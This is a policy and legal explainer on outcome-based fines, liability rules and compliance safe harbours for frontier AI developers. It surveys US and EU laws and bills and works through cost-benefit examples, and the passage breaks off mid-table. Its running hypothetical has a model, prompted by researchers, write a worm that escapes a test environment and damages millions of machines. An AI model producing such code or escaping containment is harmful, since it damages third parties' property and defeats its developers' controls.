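# Would large fines without a compliance safe harbour change how AI companies weigh tail risks?

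## What are an outcome-based penalty and a compliance safe harbour?

An outcome-based penalty is a payment that a company owes because harm occurred, either as a fine to the state or as damages to the victims. A compliance safe harbour is a rule that frees a company from some or all of its liability because it met a stated standard. Both are debated for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by computing power or revenue. A lawmaker worried about a rare AI catastrophe can make the developer pay for the harm, or can set a safety standard in advance and shield developers that meet it. The two approaches conflict when a developer meets the standard but an accident causes harm anyway.

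Suppose researchers at an AI company are testing what a powerful new model can do, and they prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment measures, escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines, doing heavy property damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) uses this scenario to illustrate careless development. Suppose we add to the paper's scenario that the company holds a valid safety certificate. Some months earlier, an authorised body checked the company's security and confirmed that it met all the safety requirements in a certified standard. (Some AI bills would have the government license private bodies to do these checks and call them independent verification organisations, or IVOs.) Should the company have to pay for the damage?

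The company can argue that it did what the inspectors required, and that if the requirements were too weak, the people who wrote them should have asked for more. The owners of the wrecked machines can argue that they never agreed to the experiment, that the company chose to run it, and that it knew more about the model than any inspector did. A court can hear both arguments if there is no safe harbour, but a full safe harbour decides the matter in the company's favour in advance.

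### Acting before harm and acting after it

*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), divides interventions into those that try to prevent harm (*ex ante*), such as licences, tests before release and limits on what a model can do, and those that respond to it (*ex post*), such as incident reports and duties to take down harmful content. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, has elements of both, because the money arrives after the harm but the threat of having to pay operates beforehand. For catastrophes, the threat is what matters, because a payment afterwards repairs little. Any safety benefit comes from what the developer expected to pay when it was deciding how careful to be.

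Prevention has an advantage when harm is irreversible. But it requires predicting the harm, which Curl and Rozenshtein think is hard for a technology with so many uses, and rules based on poor predictions can easily be too broad.

A fine is an outcome-based penalty only if it depends on harm occurring. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The state can fine the firm for using the tank, whether or not it leaks, or fine it only if the tank ruptures. In principle, the two approaches can deter equally well. If the tank has a 1 in 100 chance of a spill that does $10 million of harm, a $100,000 fine for using the tank and a $10 million fine for a spill both give the owner an expected payment of $100,000.

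If the disaster is rarer, with odds of 1 in 10,000, the penalty for the outcome has to be 10,000 times the penalty for the act, and the firm may not have that much money. Polinsky and Shavell give this as one reason for penalising acts. They also point out that the expected harm from an act may be hard to calculate, while the actual harm is often easy to establish once it has happened, which favours penalising outcomes. This point has some force for AI, because nobody has a reliable figure for the odds of a worm escaping.

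### Fines and damages

A fine goes to the state. A regulator or public prosecutor brings the case, and legislation usually sets the amount or a maximum. Damages go to victims who sue, and the court starts from the size of their loss. Polinsky and Shavell explain the split between public and private enforcement by who holds the information. Victims who know who harmed them will sue, which brings their knowledge into the legal system. When victims don't know, public investigators have to identify the culprit. AI may produce many cases of this second kind. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a criminal steals someone's bank login with the help of an AI system, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

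The amount owed can also differ from the loss. Punitive damages go to the victim but exceed the victim's loss, because their purpose is to deter. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, gives the economic rationale for exceeding the loss: if an injurer pays only with probability *q*, damages have to equal the harm multiplied by 1/*q*. If victims can hold a developer responsible for a $1 billion loss only one time in four, damages have to be $4 billion for the developer's expected payment to equal the harm. The same arithmetic applies to fines.

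Lawmakers can combine fines with private lawsuits. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, provides for both private suits and civil penalties sought by a state's Attorney General. Both would cost the company money if a disaster happened. The distinction matters for safe harbours, though, because a rule can protect a company from the state's fine but not from victims' lawsuits, or the reverse.

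### Strict liability, negligence and tail risk

Under strict liability, as Shavell defines it, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than courts require (due care). Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States at present. State courts have not settled whether software counts as a "product", which would bring in a somewhat stricter body of law. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would keep negligence and add strict liability for catastrophic harm.

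A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose a developer's testing programme carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $50 billion catastrophe (the figures are invented). The expected harm is $50 million a year. The developer internalises this harm if it bears the cost itself and so counts it when deciding. If better containment would cost $20 million a year and halve the chance, it would prevent $25 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that internalises the harm will buy it. A negligence rule can also lead the developer to buy the containment, if courts would regard it as due care and the developer wants to avoid liability.

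The rules differ in who bears the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the required precautions. Even with better containment, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of the catastrophe, or $25 million a year in expected harm. Strict liability puts this risk on the developer, while negligence leaves it with the victims. The difference affects the developer's activity level, meaning how much of the risky activity it does rather than how carefully it does it. A developer that does not pay for residual risk has no financial reason to run fewer dangerous tests. Shavell extends the point to any behaviour that courts would find hard to write into a standard of care, giving research and development as an example.

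All of this assumes that the developer can pay. A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it may cause, and almost any company could be judgment-proof for catastrophes on this scale.

### How much protection compliance can give

Safe harbours can be ranked on a five-step scale of strength, from a certificate that has no effect in court to one that ends the case.

1. No effect. The court decides without looking at the certificate. This is rare but real: Wittlin (2024), in *Evidence of Compliance*, reports that in late 2023 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court broadly declared evidence of compliance inadmissible in product liability cases. A few other states take the same line.

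2. Evidence of care. The company may show its certificate, and the jury gives it whatever weight it thinks right. Most American courts work this way. Arkansas has put a version into statute, which the legal reference site FindLaw reproduces: compliance with government standards counts as evidence that a product is not unreasonably dangerous in the matters those standards cover.

3. Mitigation of the fine. The company is still liable but pays the state less. *Safe harbour* often has a slightly different sense in this setting. The provisions in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) follow regimes in which a company that finds its own violations through systematic audits, discloses them promptly and corrects them can receive a reduced penalty, or in some cases immunity. The reward there is for owning up to a breach, where a compliance safe harbour rewards the absence of one.

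4. Rebuttable presumption of care. The court assumes that the certified company was careful unless the other side proves that it was not. The victims can still win, but they have to find the evidence, and most of it will be inside the company.

5. Full immunity. The certified company owes nothing for the harm that the rule covers. A model statute for US state legislatures, ALEC's *Regulatory Compliance Congruity with Liability Act*, has an option of this kind: if a product complies with the regulations or an agency approved it, the maker is not liable for the aspect that complied, though defects in manufacturing fall outside the protection.

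On this scale, mitigation concerns fines, while the other steps arise mostly in suits for damages. Evidence of care or a presumption of care can help a company only where care is in dispute. Care is not in dispute under pure strict liability, so a certificate proving that the developer took proper care would not reduce what it owes for the worm, and only a rule that cuts or cancels the payment would help.

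### The common-law position

The common law, which judges develop case by case, treats breach and compliance differently. Breach of a safety rule usually proves negligence. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, a company is negligent if it violates, without excuse, a statute meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. The excuses are narrow, and include cases where the company used reasonable care in trying to comply or where obeying would have been more dangerous than disobeying. A minority of American jurisdictions give breach less weight.

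Compliance, by contrast, is only evidence of care. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) traces this rule to *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*, an 1892 Supreme Court case about a collision at a railway crossing. The railway had taken the precautions required by statute. The Court held that this was not a complete defence, because neither legislators nor railway commissioners could settle in advance what ordinary care would mean at every crossing. Later restatements of the law kept the rule.

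In a numerical example from *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007), the regulator requires a precaution level of 40. A company at 39 is negligent because it breached the regulation, but a company at 40 may be negligent too, since the court might think that reasonable care meant 50. According to the paper, the outcome is similar in most European legal systems, although in Germany and Portugal a breach creates only a rebuttable presumption of fault.

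Geistfeld argues, against long-standing criticism of the rule, that it need not be disrespectful to the regulator, because the regulator and the court may be answering different questions. Reasonable care requires a precaution when its burden *B* is smaller than *PL*, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a company's duty of care covers two risks and the regulator considered only the first. The regulator requires any precaution for which *B* < *PL*₁, while the court has to ask whether *B* < *PL*₁ + *PL*₂.

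In the worm case, the certifier considered the theft of models by outsiders, an expected loss of $30 million, but not code that the model itself might release, an expected loss of $50 million. A $60 million security measure that guards against both costs more than the $30 million loss the certifier counted but less than the $80 million total a court would count. The court can therefore accept everything the certifier decided and still find the developer careless for not adopting the measure.

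But if the regulator did consider the full range of risks and precautions, and set the standard at the level it believed best, Geistfeld thinks a court should defer to that decision, and compliance can become a complete defence. A thorough AI standard might therefore give companies that comply with it considerable protection in court, even without a safe harbour statute, though a thin one would give them little.

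### Mandatory standards without a safe harbour

A company can be required to meet a safety standard and still have to pay when it causes harm, so opposing a safe harbour does not mean opposing safety standards. American carmakers have worked under this arrangement for decades. Federal law sets safety standards for their vehicles, and under the same statute, which De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci quote, compliance "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Federal regulators also oversee vaccines, but in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the National Vaccine Act bars all state tort claims that a vaccine's design is defective.

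A safe harbour does not need a mandatory standard either. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, California's SB 813 would have shielded AI developers who complied with third-party standards, even if no law contained those standards. Certification could also change the liability rule without ending liability. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer that would ordinarily apply strict liability to AI not certified as safe by a dedicated agency.

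*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) gives an economic case for using standards and liability together. In its model, the regulator knows too little about the risk, and the injurer may escape suit or be unable to pay, so each instrument makes up for some of the other's failures.

### Two questions in one

To determine whether large fines without a safe harbour would change how AI companies weigh tail risks, we need to know whether the prospect of a large outcome-based penalty affects a developer's decisions at all and, if it does, whether removing the safe harbour affects them further.

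A large penalty may do very little, with or without a safe harbour, if the developer could never pay it or its managers ignore such unlikely events. If the penalty can influence the developer, the effect of removing the safe harbour depends on how much protection it gave. If a compliance certificate counts only as evidence, the developer is already largely exposed to the penalty, so removing the safe harbour would probably change little. If certification gives full immunity, a certified developer owes nothing whether the statute sets the penalty at $1 million or $100 billion, so it faces the penalty only if the safe harbour is removed.

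## Which AI laws and bills punish outcomes, and which protect compliant companies?

As of December 2026, the AI safety laws in force punish developers more for breaking procedural rules than for causing harm. California and the European Union can fine a frontier developer for failing to publish a safety plan, report an incident or keep its own commitments, and New York will have similar powers from January 2027. These laws mostly leave compensation for harm to ordinary liability law. Legislators and campaigners have proposed full immunity for developers that publish safety plans, and strict liability for catastrophes, but neither proposal has become law.

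### Immunity in exchange for a published safety plan

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would offer the broadest protection. A developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it had published a safety and security protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. The protection would cover careless developers, but not those that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This is step 5 on the scale of protection, full immunity, with an exception for the worst conduct. OpenAI backed the bill (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

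A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

These thresholds shield developers from liability for the largest accidents, which a lawmaker worried about tail risk would most want to deter. A developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of damage would face ordinary negligence suits, but would be immune if the damage came to $1.1 billion. Suppose a developer faces a 1 in 100 chance of a $500 million accident and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 billion one. The larger accident represents $50 million of expected harm and the smaller one $5 million, yet the developer could have to pay damages only for the smaller one.

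The conditions for immunity are also easy to meet. The protocol has to contain a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, risk thresholds, mitigations and security practices, but the developer chooses the thresholds and may redact the protocol to protect trade secrets. The developer has to state "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, so a statement that it will use none appears to be enough. SB 3444 doesn't require any outside body to confirm that the protocol is adequate, so it involves no certified standard.

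A developer with a protocol of this kind can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice, or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have had roughly this sort of agreement with the US government since 2024. Read literally, the bill would treat a developer that qualifies in either way as having met all the conditions, including following its own protocol, even if it broke that protocol. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counts. If California's law is similar enough, a large developer could get immunity in Illinois for doing what California already requires.

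The escaped worm from the previous section would be a hard case under this bill, because the two main conditions for protection refer to the model's release, and that model was still in testing. A court would have to decide whether a developer can claim protection for a model it never released.

The bill has not progressed. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026) page shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. The page shows no committee vote up to that date.

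The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is one of two other bills that offered narrower protection. It would give developers immunity when professionals such as doctors, lawyers or engineers use an AI tool in their work and an error harms a client. The developer would have to publish documentation of how the model works and where it fails, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Congress has not passed the bill. It would matter little for catastrophes, since few would happen through a professional's advice to a client.

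California's failed SB 813 was closer to the certified standard described earlier. It would have given certified developers a shield against suits for personal injury and property damage, which puts the bill at step 4 or 5, depending on how far victims could contest the certificate. The design resembles the policy analyst Dean Ball's proposal for private governance of AI, and Connecticut's pilot scheme for IVOs draws on related ideas.

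Some states already protect companies that follow a standard, though for other kinds of harm. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes safe harbours for companies that use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In Texas, a company can avoid the state's penalties if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance. The Texas law targets conduct such as building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Its largest penalties are in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to the threat of fines in the billions.

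### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (ARCH Act), declares that developing, training and releasing frontier models is an abnormally dangerous activity, the same legal category as using explosives. It imposes strict liability on that basis. According to the bill's findings, compliance with industry practice makes no difference under this rule, so a certificate of compliance would not protect the developer in a suit for damages.

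The ARCH Act defines harm as catastrophic if at least 100 people die, at least 500 suffer substantial injury or illness, property damage exceeds $1 billion, or critical infrastructure is significantly disrupted. The deaths, injuries and damage can accumulate over 12 months and across all of a developer's models. Unrelated deaths could therefore add up to trigger liability, so the bill covers more than tail risks.

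The fines are small compared with the harm. A state's Attorney General could seek up to $5 million per violation. If a $50 billion catastrophe counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be 0.01 per cent of the loss. The bill does not define a violation, so a court might count 100 deaths as 100 violations, but even then the maximum would be $500 million. The bill removes the cap only when the harm involves critical infrastructure. That exception could cover a worm that shut down hospitals or power companies, but probably not one that wrecked only home computers.

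The ARCH Act would therefore work mainly through damages. Victims could sue individually or as a class without having to prove negligence or a defect. The bill does not multiply damages to make up for cases in which a developer avoids paying, but it would make those cases less likely by removing some of the issues on which victims could lose.

Several other provisions would stop the liability from ending up elsewhere:

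- If one company trained a base model and another company modified it, victims could collect the whole sum from either, and the two could then settle their shares between themselves.
- Businesses and individuals that only use a model would owe nothing under the Act, though other laws would still apply to them.
- A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.
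- A contract could not require anyone other than a frontier developer to cover a developer's liability.

The last of these may go further than the drafters intended. Read literally, the clause would void a developer's liability insurance, because the policy is a contract that shifts the developer's liability to an insurer, which is not a frontier developer. The complaint in the bill's findings is about contracts that push liability onto customers, which suggests that customers were the target. A state that adopted the text would be wise to exempt insurers.

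A model bill has no legal force until a legislature adopts it. A proposal with similar aims has reached Congress, but only as a discussion draft. Representative Lori Trahan released the draft, called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It concerns harm by AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. It would also hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would put the draft at step 1 as well.

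Other federal proposals mix strict liability with tests of fault. The AI LEAD Act, for example, would create federal product liability for AI. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists the bill's grounds for suing, which include defective design, failure to warn and unreasonably dangerous defects present at deployment. The law firm traces parts of the bill to a model act from ALEC, which has another model statute that offers makers of compliant products a way to avoid liability.

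According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the act would also apply to any suit that begins after enactment, even if the harm or the conduct came earlier. That may be fair to victims, but it cannot make a developer more careful in decisions it has already made.

A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn circulated in March 2026 would let victims bring negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, it would also override state AI rules, so it is hard to judge from the new claims alone how the bill would change a developer's total exposure.

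A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc adds the qualification that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Developers could therefore still dispute whether they had taken enough care, and could offer their certificates as evidence that their limits were reasonable.

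### Fines for broken procedures

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined elements of the outcome-based bills and today's procedural laws. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state could have collected a civil penalty if a developer violated the Act and the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Lawmakers had narrowed the bill in this way over the summer, after Anthropic sent a letter asking for more emphasis on deterrence.

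The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the first penalty could have been up to $100 million. Because the cap depended on training cost rather than harm, that ceiling would have been the same for a $1 billion accident as for a $50 billion one. Any liability above it would have had to come from damages.

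SB 1047 also treated a safety plan as evidence of care (step 2). The plan's quality, how faithfully the developer followed it and how it compared with other developers' plans were all relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care, but none was conclusive.

Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and drops the link between fines and harm. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious safety incidents. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer that followed its framework and still caused a catastrophe would owe no fine under SB 53. If it had broken its framework first, the cap would still be $1 million per violation, however many people died.

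The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating changes that brought it close to the Californian model and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither law gives a compliant developer immunity from suits by victims. The developer's liability in those suits depends on the common law, and a jury may weigh its published framework as evidence.

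The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, would raise the fines but keep the same basic approach. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026, with Trahan among its supporters. A developer that breaches its transparency and reporting duties could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost up to $365 million. If a model kills more than 50 people, the developer has to report the incident within 72 hours, and the fine in that part of the bill is for failing to report, not for the deaths.

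Each of the largest developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

A court that tests for reasonable care looks at each further precaution instead. In the earlier example, a developer's testing came with $50 million a year in expected harm. If the model brings $10 billion a year in benefits, an IVO could approve the developer, yet a court could still find it negligent for not buying the $20 million containment. Geistfeld's argument that courts should defer to a regulator who has already answered the same question would therefore hardly apply here.

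The bill does put some pressure on the certifier, because an IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified falls short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. An IVO therefore has a reason to write down its doubts. Those records could help victims, if they can obtain them, because a warning that the developer ignored is strong evidence of carelessness.

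The same sponsors' earlier draft, from June 2026, indicates how far they would leave victims' claims alone. It would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Trahan supports both this approach and the CLAIM Act, which shows that a lawmaker can favour mandatory audits and strict liability at once.

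Two other federal proposals would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, describes a bill Anthropic has circulated that would require testing and independent review, and would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Both proposals rely mainly on prevention. The Senate draft's duty of care could greatly affect liability, depending on who could sue for a breach and which state laws survived.

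The European Union has by far the highest fines in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for intentional or negligent breaches of the AI Act, whether or not anyone suffers harm. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

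A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet their duties. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which is mitigation (step 3). Under SB 3444 in Illinois, agreeing to be bound by the safety part of the same code would instead have helped a developer qualify for full immunity.

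Victims in Europe can also claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes producers pay for harm from defective products even without proof of fault, with no cap on the total. Courts consider safety requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, and presume a defect if the producer broke a mandatory one. Compliance helps the producer less than a breach hurts it, much as in American common law. But the directive compensates only individuals, and does not cover property used only for business. A company whose servers the worm destroyed would have to sue under national law.

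### The measures compared

The table lists the laws and bills from the strongest protection for compliant developers to the weakest. The steps show how compliance affects a developer's liability for harm, except in the EU AI Act row, where they show how compliance affects the fine.

| Measure | What triggers payment | Maximum | Effect of compliance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
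| Illinois SB 3444 | Critical harm, if intentional or reckless | None stated | Immunity (step 5) | Back in the Assignments Committee since May |
| RISE Act (US) | Harm through professional use, if reckless | None stated | Immunity (step 5) | Not passed |
| California SB 813 | Injury or property damage | Victims' losses | Shield for certified developers (step 4 or 5) | Failed |
| EU AI Act | Intentional or negligent breach | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Lower fine (step 3) | Fines possible since August 2026 |
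| California SB 53 | Breach of publication, reporting or framework duties | $1 million per violation | Evidence in victims' suits (step 2) | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Breach of similar duties | $1 million, then $3 million | Evidence in victims' suits (step 2) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Breach of transparency and reporting duties | $1 million per violation per day | Evidence, if common-law claims survive (step 2) | Introduced July 2026 |
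| California SB 1047 | Breach causing harm or imminent threat | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Relevant but not conclusive (step 2) | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (US) | Hacking by a model without reasonable limits | Civil and criminal liability | Evidence of care (step 2) | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act (US) | Harm by AI agents | Victims' losses | None (step 1) | Discussion draft |
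| ARCH Act | Catastrophic harm | Victims' losses, plus $5 million per violation (no cap for critical infrastructure) | None (step 1) | Model bill |

Bills that the current US Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The Trump administration's position

The Trump administration has rejected a liability exemption for AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the AI labs were asking for one and that Congress should not give them "a blank check on liability", as Bracken reports. He argued that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be liable for what they build. Six days later, he said on television that the government would not act as a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

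It is less clear that the labs had asked for what Bessent described. The hearing came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. In the passage Bracken quotes, Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. That looks like a request for relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Such a waiver would not stop a victim from suing. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is a better example of a lab seeking protection from liability for harm.

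Refusing an exemption also does not create a large penalty. The administration prefers existing law to new rules, and existing law has gaps. Experts quoted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) point to a lack of precedents on how careful developers must be and on how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business that uses its model. Stanciuc notes that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is difficult to show when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warns in the same article that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable.

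So a developer could have no safe harbour and still face little risk of paying. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes suits under existing law as one of the main near-term ways to get redress, and the gaps will matter most in those suits.

The administration has also threatened developers without specifying the consequences. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", Eastland reports. It warned that it would not tolerate delay. A company deciding how much to spend on containment cannot easily estimate how much such a threat could cost it.

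Alongside these threats, the administration has obtained commitments from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a 3 December Reuters report on the task force's deadlines. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. The accord is voluntary, so it sets no fine for causing harm and does not formally protect a company that keeps its promises.

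### Informal safe harbours

A statute without a safe harbour can still protect compliant companies in practice. Most fines set by statute are maximums, and an official decides whether to bring a case and how much to ask for. If the official announces that companies with an approved safety programme can expect leniency, those companies will plan for lower fines.

In its 2025 guidance on general-purpose models, the European Commission promised to place more trust in signatories of the code of practice and to focus enforcement on whether they kept to it. During the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith. Providers that didn't sign could expect more requests for information. The ceiling on fines stayed at 3 per cent of turnover, but signatories had less reason to fear a fine than other providers did.

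American criminal law specifies how much a compliance programme can reduce a fine. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, a federal court sentencing a company multiplies a base fine by a factor that depends on the company's culpability score. A typical starting score gives a factor between 1 and 2. An effective compliance programme lowers that score by three points, which cuts the factor by 60 per cent, to between 0.4 and 0.8. The company can lose this credit if it delayed reporting the offence or if senior managers took part in it.

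A discount of that size could change a developer's decision. Suppose a statute set a fine equal to the harm in the same example, so that the $20 million containment would save the developer $25 million a year in expected fines. If the developer expects a 60 per cent discount for its compliance programme, the containment would save only $10 million, and a developer that looks only at the fine would not buy it unless the programme required it.

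Guidance can also spell out what vague words in a law mean. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a developer's liability would depend on whether it had put reasonable limits on its models. If a federal agency published a list of limits it considered reasonable, developers would probably adopt those and do nothing more, and prosecutors would find it awkward to charge a company that had done everything on the list.

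Companies cannot fully rely on informal protection, because an agency can withdraw its policy and often does under a new administration. The policy also does not bind victims who sue. Who can sue therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties, so a lenient Attorney General could make them almost meaningless. Under the ARCH Act, a developer would still owe victims their full losses even if the Attorney General waived every fine.

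The accord's minimum standards could become an informal safe harbour of this kind. The Justice Department might decline to pursue a company whose auditor had confirmed that it met the standards. The company could also offer its compliance with the government's standards as evidence of care in a negligence suit.

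## How would a large penalty change a company's precautions?

Suppose a developer has no safe harbour, formal or informal, and enough money to pay for any harm it causes. If the penalty equals the harm and the developer expects to pay it, economic theory predicts that it will buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. A penalty far below the harm will barely affect its precautions against a rare disaster. This is the best case for a penalty, because real developers could not pay for the largest catastrophes.

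### The company's calculation

Shavell sets out the standard model in *Liability for Accidents*. A company spends *x* on precautions, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. An accident causes a loss *L*. If the company has to pay for that loss, it chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

which is the cost of its precautions plus its expected damages. Society's costs come to the same sum, so the company's cheapest choice is also society's. The company keeps adding precautions until the next dollar would save less than a dollar of expected damages.

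In an invented example, a disaster would do $100 billion of harm and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would halve that chance. A fully liable company expects to pay $1 billion a year in damages without the precaution and $800 million a year in total with it ($300 million for the precaution and $500 million in damages), so it takes the precaution.

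Now suppose that the only penalty is a $1 million fine. The precaution reduces the expected fine from $10,000 a year to $5,000, so the company would be spending $300 million to save $5,000. It might still do so to protect its reputation or because its staff insist, but not because of the fine. The fine would have to exceed $60 billion for the precaution to pay for itself. California's SB 1047 could have imposed a $100 million fine on a developer with a $1 billion training run, far above the ceilings in today's state laws, but even then the precaution would have reduced the expected fine by only $500,000 a year.

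Full liability also gives the company a reason to stop adding precautions once they cost more than the expected harm they prevent. Suppose another precaution costs $200 million a year and cuts the chance of disaster from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. That prevents only $100 million of expected harm, so the company won't buy the precaution, and under the model it shouldn't. Someone who thinks it should must believe that the disaster would cost more than $200 billion.

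Courts may well undervalue the loss. According to Shavell, damages for a death tend to follow the victim's lost earnings, so they are small for children and the elderly. Shavell proposes adding a fine to the damages, so that the company pays for the whole loss even though the victims' families receive only part of it. This is a reason to want both damages and outcome-based fines when a disaster kills many people.

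A negligence rule gives a company more reason to take the precaution. If courts regard the $300 million precaution as due care, the company owes full damages after a disaster if it skipped the precaution and nothing if it took it. The precaution then saves $1 billion a year in expected damages instead of $500 million, so damages of just over $30 billion would be enough to make it worthwhile. But once the company has taken due care, doubling the damages gives it no reason to do more.

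That holds only if courts judge care accurately. When courts make mistakes, Shavell finds, companies tend to exceed the standard to leave themselves a margin of safety. Nobody yet knows what courts will demand of AI developers, so a large penalty could push a developer beyond due care even under a negligence rule.

### The chance of escaping

A company also considers the chance that it won't have to pay. In the example, if courts hold the company liable only half the time, a $100 billion penalty makes the precaution worth $250 million a year, which is less than it costs. As noted earlier, the penalty has to be *L*/*q* to offset this, or $200 billion here, where *q* is the chance of having to pay.

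This rule is called the multiplier principle. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds early versions of it in the work of Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, and credits much of its modern prominence to the economist Gary Becker. The table shows how the penalty and the chance of having to pay it combine.

| Penalty for the disaster | Expected yearly payment without the precaution | Expected yearly payment with it | Saving | Worth $300 million? |
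|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, always paid | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | No |
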